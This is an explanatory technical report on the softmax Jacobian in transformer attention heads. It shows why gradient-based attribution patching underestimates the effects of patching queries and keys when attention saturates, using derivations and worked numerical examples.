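# The softmax Jacobian and why gradient attribution fails at saturated attention

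## How attention heads work and how patching measures importance

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network matters to a particular output by differentiating the output with respect to quantities inside the network. They take little compute, and researchers use them heavily on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer moves information between words through attention heads, each of which contains a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares of attention. The softmax Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each share with respect to each score. Its entries shrink towards zero when one word takes nearly all the attention, and gradient methods can then overlook the quantities that determine where the head attends.

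### Attention heads

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer starts with a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 512 numbers in the original model and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes an update for each position and adds it to the vector there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) analyzes transformers using this running sum, called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

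Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (small feed-forward networks whose hidden units are the model's neurons). An MLP layer processes each position separately, so only the attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel (eight in the original design), and the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

Take one head, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$, leaving aside the normalization that models apply before each layer. Three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value:

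$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The query belongs to the token that gathers information. Keys and values belong to the tokens it can gather from. The attention score of token $j$ for query $i$ is a scaled dot product,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The division keeps scores from growing with the width of the head: as Vaswani and colleagues point out, if the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. The softmax then gives the attention weights,

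$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{z_{im}}}.$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because this kind of language model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. The weights of one query are never negative and sum to 1. Dividing one weight by another cancels their shared denominator and leaves $a_{ij}/a_{ik} = e^{z_{ij}-z_{ik}}$, so the difference between two scores, called the score gap, is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. A gap of 10 corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000 to 1.

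What the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values, passed through one more learned matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that this formula has two separate parts. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and how it adds that information to the stream. The separation matters for gradients because a change to a value enters the sum directly, while a change to a query or key must first pass through the softmax.

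### Gradients and the backward pass

A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model from tokens to logits, and the intermediate values it produces are called activations. The gradient of an output number with respect to an activation is the list of the output's partial derivatives, one for each component of the activation. If one of these derivatives is 3, raising that component by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03, as long as the other components stay fixed and all later computations update accordingly.

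A backward pass computes gradients with the chain rule. It starts at the output and works towards the input, multiplying the derivative accumulated so far by the derivative of each operation it passes through. When an activation feeds several later operations, as everything in the residual stream does, the pass adds their contributions. One pass gives the derivative of a single output number with respect to every activation in the model, which makes gradients attractive when there are many components to compare. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the model's parameters, while attribution keeps the parameters fixed and collects the derivatives for activations.

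The backward pass evaluates each of these derivatives at the values from one forward pass, so a gradient describes the model near one input. Even when it is exactly right about tiny changes to that input, it can be badly wrong about large ones. Vaswani and colleagues had a related concern about training. They suspected that unscaled dot products grow large enough to push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients, so they divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$ to counteract this.

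### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations and measures how the output changes. It needs a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, usually the same text with one detail altered, which supplies the replacement activations. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a clean prompt that names Barcelona as a city and leaves the model to supply the country (Spain), and a corrupted prompt that names Beijing instead (China). The experimenter also picks a metric, a single number computed from the model's output, such as the log probability of "Spain".

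The procedure is short. Run the model on the corrupted input and store its activations. Run it again on the clean input, but at the chosen component overwrite the activation with the stored one, and let all later computations proceed from the altered value. The change in the metric is the component's effect. With $\mathcal{L}(x)$ for the metric on input $x$ and $n(x)$ for the activation of component $n$,

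$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

A component can be as large as a layer or as small as one neuron. Kramár and colleagues treat each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as separate components. Patching a query changes that token's scores for all the keys it can attend to. Patching a key changes that token's score for the query at its own position and at every later position. In both cases, the head recomputes its attention weights, but its values stay the same.

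The result of patching depends on the choice of prompts and metric. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version shows where it stores the language, but may not affect the components that recall facts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that measuring probability can miss components that hurt the model's performance, and they recommend measuring the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

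Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, to see what restores the behaviour. The two directions can give different results. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, while restoring one brings the output back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat patching from the corrupted run into the clean one as a test of what is necessary, and the reverse as a test of what is sufficient. From here on, patching means putting corrupted activations into the clean run, as Kramár and colleagues do.

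Activation patching is slow because it requires a separate forward pass for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, each a single neuron at a single position, for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. At a thousand forward passes per second, patching every node would take about a month for one pair of prompts. Results that hold across a whole task require an average over many pairs.

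### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from gradients. The method comes from Nanda's blog post *Attribution Patching*, where he wrote up an unfinished project from his time at the AI company Anthropic and gave much of the credit to his team there. The mathematical step is older, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda.

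Fix a component $n$. Write $u = n(x_{\text{clean}})$ and $u' = n(x_{\text{corr}})$ for its two activations, and let $F(w)$ be the metric on the clean input when the component's activation equals $w$. Activation patching measures $F(u') - F(u)$. A Taylor expansion around $u$ gives

$$F(u') = F(u) + (u'-u)^{\top}\nabla F(u) + \text{terms of second and higher order}.$$

Dropping the higher terms leaves the estimate:

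$$\hat I(n) = (u'-u)^{\top}\nabla F(u).$$

To compute the estimate, we subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one, multiply each component of the difference by the matching component of the gradient, and add up the products. The estimate is exact if $F$ is linear between $u$ and $u'$. Otherwise, its error is the sum of the terms left out.

Attribution patching needs less compute because every patch starts from the same clean run, so one backward pass from that run gives $\nabla F(u)$ for every component at once. A pair of prompts requires two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass. Each component then needs only a multiplication and a sum. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda calculated that patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward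 pass needs roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

Nanda tested the approximation by comparing the two methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. The estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, where a patch changes a lot at once. They were good for most smaller pieces, including queries and keys. However, Kramár and colleagues later found many failures among queries and keys in a larger model and linked them to saturated attention.

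Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, with activation patching or something stricter to check the top candidates. If the estimate overrates a component, the check exposes the error with one extra forward pass. False negatives are much more serious, because a component with a large patching effect that the estimate ranks as unimportant is never checked. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have used attribution patching and its variants mainly for screening, for instance to score all components of a language model at once in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), or to locate where altered instructions take effect in robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026).

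Papers differ on the input at which they take the gradient. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run and so differentiates at the corrupted input. *Conversations* (2025) and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) do the same. Kramár and colleagues differentiate at the clean input, as does *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). The choice can affect the size of an estimate as well as its sign. The slope can differ between the two inputs, so the same component can receive a large estimate under one convention and a small one under the other. The rest of this report uses the formula above, with the gradient at the clean input and the activation difference running from clean to corrupted.

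### An example with two keys

A head with one query and two keys is small enough to work through by hand. Let $s = z_1 - z_2$ be its score gap. With only two tokens the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function:

$$a_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} = \text{sigmoid}(s), \qquad a_2 = 1 - a_1.$$

If the first token has value 1, the second has value 0, and the metric is the head's output, then the metric equals $a_1 \cdot 1 + a_2 \cdot 0 = \text{sigmoid}(s)$.

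The score gap is 10 on the clean input and −10 on the corrupted input. This happens, for example, if the queries and keys have one component each, the keys are 1 and 0 on both inputs, and the query is 10 on the clean input and −10 on the corrupted one. We patch the query.

The numbers are invented, so the results computed from them are not measurements of a real model. But the shape of the curve is less artificial than it may look. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of the dot product of that key and the query, however many other tokens there are.

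Patching the query moves practically all the attention from the first token to the second, and the metric falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005. The true effect of the patch is therefore −0.9999.

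## How the softmax derivative ties every attention weight to every score

A gradient method needs the softmax Jacobian to estimate the effect of patching a query or a key. This Jacobian has one row for each attention weight and one column for each score. A head applies the softmax to each query separately, so every query has its own Jacobian, and the scores of one query do not affect the weights of another. We can therefore fix one query, drop its index, and write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for its scores and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for its weights.

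### The Jacobian entry by entry

Write $Z = \sum_m e^{z_m}$ for the denominator of the softmax, so that $a_j = e^{z_j}/Z$. Raising any score $z_k$ raises $Z$ at the rate $e^{z_k}$, but it changes the numerator of $a_j$ only if $k = j$. The quotient rule gives two cases:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_j} = \frac{e^{z_j}Z - e^{z_j}e^{z_j}}{Z^2} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{e^{z_j}e^{z_k}}{Z^2} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \neq j).$$

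If $\delta_{jk}$ equals 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, both cases fit the single formula $a_j(\delta_{jk} - a_k)$. As a matrix,

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^{\top},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(a)$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $aa^{\top}$ has the product $a_j a_k$ in row $j$ and column $k$. The scores themselves have dropped out, so anyone who knows a head's attention weights can write down its Jacobian.

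The off-diagonal entries are negative because raising one token's score enlarges the denominator that all tokens share. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that this dependence of each weight on all the others helps capture complex relationships but complicates training. Some models avoid it by applying a sigmoid to each score separately. Each weight then responds only to its own score, so the Jacobian is diagonal (*Better Models, Faster Training*, 2026).

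Take scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The Jacobian is

$$J \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.223 & -0.163 & -0.060 \\ -0.163 & 0.185 & -0.022 \\ -0.060 & -0.022 & 0.082 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of the Jacobian shows how the first weight responds to each of the three scores. The first column has the same numbers and shows how each weight responds to the first score. If that score rises by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts changes of 0.0223, −0.0163 and −0.0060 in the weights. Recomputing the softmax with scores of 2.1, 1 and 0 gives changes of 0.0219, −0.0160 and −0.0059, so the linear prediction is good for a change this small.

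### Shifts, variances and the limit of one half

Each row of the Jacobian sums to zero. In row $j$, the diagonal entry is $a_j(1-a_j)$, and the other entries sum to $-a_j(1-a_j)$ because the other weights sum to $1-a_j$. This matches the fact that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to all scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which leaves every weight unchanged. This holds for constants of any size, so when a patch raises all of a query's scores equally, a gradient estimate of zero is correct.

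The columns sum to zero as well, because the weights always add up to 1, so an increase in one must be offset by decreases in the others. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) explains why $J$ is symmetric. The softmax is the gradient of $\log Z$, so $J$ is a matrix of second derivatives, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

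Now let all the scores change at once by small amounts $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Multiplying $J$ by this list gives the changes in the weights:

$$(Jc)_j = a_j(c_j - \bar c), \qquad \bar c = \sum_k a_k c_k.$$

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses the Jacobian in this form in its proofs. This form is easier to interpret than the matrix. A token gains weight if its score rises by more than the attention-weighted average of all the score changes, and loses weight if its score rises by less.

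Multiplying each of these changes by $c_j$ and adding them up produces the quadratic form of the matrix:

$$c^{\top} J c = \sum_j a_j c_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j a_j c_j\Big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_a(c).$$

The quadratic form $c^{\top}Jc$ is the variance of the score change $c_j$ when token $j$ is drawn at random with the attention weights as probabilities. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) use this fact in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* to show that $J$ is positive semidefinite, which means that neither the quadratic form nor any eigenvalue of $J$ can be negative. The form is zero only if all the $c_j$ are equal, which is the constant shift again. In the example above, raising only the first score by 1 means $c = (1, 0, 0)$, and the variance is $0.665 \times 0.335 = 0.223$, the top left entry of the matrix.

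The largest eigenvalue of $J$, which measures the most the weight vector can move per unit of movement in the scores, is at most 1/2. In row $j$, the diagonal entry is $a_j(1-a_j)$ and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same amount. The total is $2a_j(1-a_j)$, which peaks at 1/2 when $a_j = 1/2$, and no eigenvalue of a matrix can exceed the largest such sum over its rows. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the bound holds for a whole family of norms and that no smaller constant works. In the Euclidean norm, two equally weighted tokens reach the bound exactly, while larger numbers of tokens only approach it as two weights approach 1/2 and the rest approach 0.

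Older papers disagree about this constant. Gao and Pavel gave 1, a valid but loose bound that many later papers repeated. Nair also cites a paper that claimed 1/4, which is too small. A single entry of $J$ can't exceed 1/4, but a change in scores usually acts through several entries. With two tokens, every entry has size $a_1a_2$. If one score rises and the other falls by the same amount, the contributions from both columns add, so the eigenvalue is $2a_1a_2$.

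The actual eigenvalue depends on how the head distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that it lies between the second-largest weight and $a_{(1)}(1 - a_{(1)} + a_{(2)})$, where $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. For the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, these limits are 0.245 and 0.385, and the exact value is 0.371. The row totals give a weaker upper limit of 0.445. In a large vision transformer processing ImageNet photographs, the new upper limit was on average 3.5% too high, while the limit from the row totals was 85% too high. Both upper limits fall to zero as one weight approaches 1, which is why gradients vanish when attention saturates.

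### From the metric back to the scores

A backward pass arrives at the softmax from the output side. Let $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$ be the weighted sum of values, so that the head's output is $h = W_O\, o$, and let $r$ be the gradient of the metric $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $o$. The sum is linear in the weights, so the gradient on weight $j$ is just a dot product,

$$g_j = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = r \cdot v_j.$$

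The chain rule then multiplies these gradients by the Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k g_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j} = a_j(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k a_k g_k.$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the formula for a training loss, and the same steps work for any metric. The score gradient is the attention the token receives multiplied by how far its $g_j$ lies above or below the weighted average.

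To put numbers on this, give the three tokens from the example values of 1, 3 and 0, and let the metric be the head's output. Then the $g_j$ are also 1, 3 and 0, and their weighted average is 1.399. The score gradients are

$$0.665 \times (1 - 1.399) \approx -0.266, \qquad 0.245 \times (3 - 1.399) \approx 0.392, \qquad 0.090 \times (0 - 1.399) \approx -0.126.$$

Raising the first token's score lowers the metric even though the token's value is positive, because the extra attention comes partly from the second token, whose value is three times as large. By contrast, $g_1 = 1$ measures the effect of raising the first weight alone, which the softmax never allows because the weights have to sum to 1. Attributing importance to weights and attributing it to scores can therefore give a token's contribution opposite signs.

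Because the formula subtracts the average, adding the same number to every $g_j$ does not change the score gradients. They are all zero when all the $g_j$ are equal, which happens when the attended tokens have the same value vector.

The first factor, $a_j$, is small for most tokens in practice. *LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2025) found that about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 during training of a language model with 2.2 billion parameters. This is partly arithmetic, since a query that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001.

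Training itself may concentrate attention. Each training step moves scores against the gradient of the loss, so scores rise for tokens whose values reduce the loss more than average. Each value receives updates in proportion to the attention on it, so it adapts to the queries that already use it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that these two processes reinforce each other until queries specialize in particular values. Their first-order derivation and simulations on small synthetic tasks give reason to expect concentrated heads, but don't show how many there are in large models.

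### Derivatives with respect to queries and keys

The score of token $j$ is $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, so its derivative with respect to the query is $k_j/\sqrt{d}$. Putting this in place of $c_j$ in the formula for $Jc$ gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial q} = \frac{a_j}{\sqrt d}\,(k_j - \bar k), \qquad \bar k = \sum_m a_m k_m,$$

a result with a full proof in *Making Transformers Logical* (2026). A token gains attention when the query moves towards the part of its key that differs from the average key. To get the change in the head's weighted sum of values, multiply by $v_j$ and add over the tokens:

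$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j a_j\, v_j (k_j - \bar k)^{\top} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j a_j\,(v_j - \bar v)(k_j - \bar k)^{\top} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_a(v, k)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average value, which equals $o$. Subtracting it in the second step changes nothing, because the deviations $k_j - \bar k$ average to zero under the attention weights. The result is the covariance of values and keys, with the attention weights as probabilities. Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, write the same derivative as $V^{\top} J K/\sqrt{d}$, with the keys and values stacked as the rows of $K$ and $V$, and call $J$ the softmax covariance factor.

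A small change to the query thus alters the output only if the keys and values of the attended tokens vary together. Because this covariance is between two different sets of vectors, it need not be symmetric or positive semidefinite, as *Jeva* (2026) points out, although $J$ is both. In the three-token example, the scores come from a query of 1 and keys of 2, 1 and 0, with $d = 1$, and the covariance of these keys with the values 1, 3 and 0 is negative, at −0.140. Increasing the query favours the first token, which has the largest key but a value below the weighted average of 1.399, so the output falls. Multiplying each score gradient by the corresponding key and adding the products gives the same result: $-0.266 \times 2 + 0.392 \times 1 - 0.126 \times 0 = -0.140$.

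The eigenvalues of $J$ are at most 1/2, but this derivative has no fixed limit. Sridhar and Johansen bound its size by $\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert K\rVert/(2\sqrt d)$, which grows with the keys and values. Kim and colleagues used this to prove that the output of ordinary dot-product attention can change arbitrarily fast with its input. They set one token's vector to zero, which makes its query zero and its attention uniform. The derivative then contains the variance of the other tokens' vectors, which has no upper limit. How strongly a head responds to its query therefore depends on the spread of its keys and values as well as on its attention weights.

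A single key is simpler because it affects only one of the query's scores. Changing $k_j$ changes $z_j$ at the rate $q/\sqrt d$, and

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial k_j} = \frac{a_j}{\sqrt d}\,(v_j - \bar v)\, q^{\top}.$$

Only the part of a change in $k_j$ that points along the query contributes to this derivative, because a perpendicular part of any size leaves the score unchanged. The derivative also has the weight $a_j$ as a factor, so it is small for a key that receives little attention unless that key's value is very far from the average.

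A key's total gradient is a sum over all the queries that can attend to it, which brings back the index $i$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\,(g_{ij} - \bar g_i)\, q_i.$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the gradient with respect to the weight that query $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\bar g_i$ is the average of these gradients, weighted by query $i$'s attention. The terms can have different signs, since more attention to the same token may help at one position and hurt at another.

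### The value path and the score path

Values bypass the softmax, so the derivative of $o_i$ with respect to $v_j$ is $a_{ij}$ times the identity matrix. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, includes a derivation for models in which several heads share one value. Each of those heads contributes its own attention weight, and the contributions are summed after each passes through its head's output matrix.

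A general change to a head's input alters its values and its attention weights together. The head's output is a sum of products of the two, so the product rule splits the change into two parts, as in the worked example on attention in *Named Tensor Notation* (2021). For small changes $dv_j$ in the values and $dz_j$ in the scores,

$$do = \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, dv_j}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (J\,dz)_j\, v_j}_{\text{score path}}.$$

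In the value path, the values change while the attention weights stay fixed. The softmax Jacobian appears only in the score path, where changes in the scores alter the attention weights while the values stay fixed.

We can also write the split in terms of the residual stream. For the output at position $i$ and the residual stream at position $j$,

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = W_O\Big[\, a_{ij} W_V \;+\; \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt d}(v_j - \bar v_i)\, q_i^{\top} W_K \;+\; \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sqrt d}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a_i}(v,k)\, W_Q \Big].$$

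The first term is the value path. The second and third are the score path, through the key and the query respectively. The query term appears only when $i = j$ because a position's query affects only its own output. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) has the same three terms in slightly different notation. A gradient with respect to the residual stream adds the three terms, so it can be large because of the value path even if the score path contributes almost nothing. Computing separate gradients for queries, keys and values keeps the terms separate.

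The two paths also differ in how well a gradient handles large changes. If a patch changes the values by $\Delta v_j$ and the weights by $\Delta a_j$, the exact change in the weighted sum is

$$\Delta o = \sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\,\Delta v_j.$$

A first-order estimate computes the first sum exactly, replaces the true $\Delta a$ in the second with the linear prediction $J\,\Delta z$, and omits the third. When a patch replaces only a value, the second and third sums are zero, so any error in the estimate must come from the layers after the head. When it replaces only a query or a key, the first and third sums are zero, and the whole estimate depends on how well $J\,\Delta z$ approximates the change in attention.

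The patch in the two-key example replaces only the query. The keys are 1 and 0, and so are the values. Their covariance under the attention weights is therefore $a_1a_2$, which is also the slope of the sigmoid. The estimated effect of patching the query is the change in the score gap, −20, multiplied by $a_1a_2$ at the clean input.

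## When attention weights stop responding to scores

In the two-key example, the product $a_1a_2$ is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and about 0.000045 when they differ by 10. At that gap, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights, even though reversing the gap would shift the head's attention to the second token. With any number of tokens, the weights become similarly insensitive to small score changes once one token takes nearly all the attention.

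### How small the derivatives become

Write the largest weight as $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon$ is the attention left for all other tokens together. The trace of the softmax Jacobian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, then satisfies

$$\mathrm{tr}\,J = \sum_j a_j(1-a_j) = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2 \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the largest weight alone contributes $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ to the sum of squares. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, none of which is negative, so the largest eigenvalue is at most $2\varepsilon$. No entry of $J$ can exceed the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so the derivative of any weight with respect to any score is also at most $2\varepsilon$ in absolute value. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger saturation and a lower limit, which is 0.1 for a top weight of 0.95 and 0.0002 for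 a top weight of 0.9999.

Sridhar and Johansen derive the same limit on the largest eigenvalue from the row totals and use it to show that the derivative with respect to the query cannot exceed $2\varepsilon\lVert V\rVert\lVert K\rVert/\sqrt d$. Large keys and values can therefore partly offset a small $\varepsilon$. Multiplying the scores in the three-token example by 5, from 2, 1 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0, changes the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005. The top diagonal entry falls from 0.223 to 0.0067 and the trace from 0.490 to 0.013. If the scores grew because the query grew fivefold, the derivative of the output with respect to the query shrinks from −0.140 to −0.013. If the keys grew fivefold instead, it shrinks only to −0.066, because the keys are also a factor in the derivative. As the gap between scores widens further, $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially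 while the keys grow only linearly, so the derivative still goes to zero.

Concentrated attention need not be saturated. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* measures how much attention can move in total when every score may rise or fall by the same small amount. Per unit of score change, the weights move by at most

$$\theta = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big),$$

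where $p(S)$ is the combined weight of a group of tokens $S$. The quantity $\theta$ reaches its maximum of 1 when some group holds exactly half the attention. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 reach it, although they are more concentrated than an even spread, and so does a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens out of a thousand. If one token holds $1-\varepsilon$ and this is at least half, then $\theta = 4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.19 for a top weight of 0.95. The sensitivity disappears only when a single token dominates.

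### The required gap grows with context length

Suppose the top token leads $n-1$ competitors, all with equal scores, by a gap $D$. Dividing the softmax by the top token's exponential gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{(n-1)e^{-D}}{1+(n-1)e^{-D}} \le (n-1)e^{-D}.$$

If the competitors' scores differ, the bound holds with $D$ as the gap to the highest of those scores. With a gap of 10, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00005 for one competitor but about 0.04 for 999.

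Rearranging the same formula gives a top weight of $\text{sigmoid}(D - \log(n-1))$, which depends on how far the gap exceeds the logarithm of the number of competitors. For a top weight of 0.95, the gap must be about 2.9 with one competitor, 9.9 with 999 and 14.5 with 99,999. A head with the same queries and keys can thus be saturated on a short prompt and responsive on a long one. Real competitors have unequal scores, and the few highest often contribute most of the sum, so $\log n$ is only a rough guide to the gap a particular head needs.

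When the gaps are small compared with $\log n$, attention spreads out. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) analyses a simplified model of long contexts and finds that gradients do not flow through the attention block if the factor that multiplies the scores is below a sharp threshold. Under perfectly even attention, each token has weight $1/n$, so no single entry of $J$ exceeds $1/n$, but the trace is $1-1/n$, its maximum. Changing one key then has little effect, but changing the query can still move a lot of attention if it raises half the scores and lowers the rest. Small individual derivatives are therefore not enough to show that attention is saturated.

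### A weight near 1 and a weight near 0

Zheng and colleagues distinguish two situations in which softmax derivatives vanish. If one weight is close to 1, all entries of $J$ are close to zero. If some weight is close to 0 and no other weight dominates, only the entries in that token's row and column are close to zero. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the entries among the first two tokens have magnitudes near the maximum of 0.25, while those involving the third have magnitudes below 0.001.

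One equation describes how a weight behaves in both situations. The odds of token $j$, $a_j/(1-a_j)$, equal $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum of the other tokens' exponentials. Raising its score by $t$ multiplies these odds by $e^t$, so the new weight $a_j'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{a_j'}{1-a_j'} = \log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j} + t.$$

As the score rises by $t$, the weight follows a sigmoid curve and reaches one half at $t = \log\big((1-a_j)/a_j\big)$, which is approximately $\log(1/a_j)$ when the initial weight $a_j$ is small. The weight stays small until the score has risen by about that much.

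When a query attends evenly to 1,000 keys, each key has a weight of 0.001, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the key's own score is $0.001 \times 0.999$. If one key's score rises by 10, the linear estimate of the increase in its weight is about 0.01, but the weight actually rises to 0.957. The weight is 0.007 after a rise of 2, 0.13 after a rise of 5, and one half after a rise of 6.9, which is $\log 999$. The linear estimate is too small by a factor of about 96, even though the attention started as far from saturated as it could be.

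Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this into a threshold. If a token starts with weight $a$ and $L = \log(1/a)$, a score increase of at least $L + t$ raises the weight to at least $\text{sigmoid}(t)$. An increase of at most $L - t$ leaves it at or below $\text{sigmoid}(-t-\log(1-a))$, which is approximately $\text{sigmoid}(-t)$ for small $a$. They use this to explain why copying one learned direction of a token's state into another run can draw attention to that token when copying the whole state does not. The whole state may contain almost nothing that matches the head's query, while the chosen direction can push the score past the threshold.

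The curve is reversed for a weight near 1. In the two-key example, narrowing the gap from 10 to 5 lowers the top weight only from 0.99995 to 0.9933. The weight then drops to 0.0067 as the gap goes from 5 to −5, and barely changes from −5 to −10. Nearly 99% of the change occurs in the middle half of the path, which a gradient at either end does not measure.

The derivative with respect to a token's key contains the factors $a_j$ and $v_j - \bar v$. For an ignored token, it is small because $a_j$ is near 0. For a token with a weight near 1, it is small because the average value $\bar v$ is almost equal to $v_j$. A weight near 1 therefore suppresses the gradients through that position's attention to its query and to every key it can attend to, whereas a weight near 0 suppresses only the gradient to the ignored key. Attribution patching can produce false negatives in either case.

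### Division by the square root of the key dimension

The factor $1/\sqrt d$ in the attention score keeps heads from saturating at the start of training. In the original transformer, each query and key has 64 components. If these are independent with unit variance, which is the assumption behind the scaling, a dot product has a standard deviation of 8, and the difference between two dot products with the same query has a standard deviation of about 11. Without the scaling factor, random vectors would often saturate a head that attends to only a few tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.4. Among 1,000 keys with normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1, the highest score is around 3.2, and its token gets a weight of only about 0.015.

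This protection depends on the assumption about the components, which may not hold during training. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it can stretch a vector, and *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) shows how their growth in the attention matrices can inflate the scores and saturate the softmax. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism for unstable training but notes that its inequality does not prove instability. Duvvuri and Dhillon recount that developers of large vision transformers encountered instability with sharply peaked attention and responded by normalizing the queries and keys before taking the dot product.

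### Vanishing query and key gradients in training

Training studies measure gradients of the loss with respect to a model's parameters, but these gradients pass through the same Jacobian as attribution gradients. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) trained small vision transformers on images with two handwritten digits and two pieces of clothing. The correct answer was the garment at the top right if the digits matched, and the one at the bottom left otherwise. The loss depended only on the final answer, so the model had to learn that the digits mattered without direct supervision.

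With the usual scaling, seven of ten runs learned to use the digits, after an average of 207 passes through the data. Before that, the models recognized clothing but chose between the two garments almost at random. In the first layer, the gradients for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those for $W_V$, which do not pass through the softmax.

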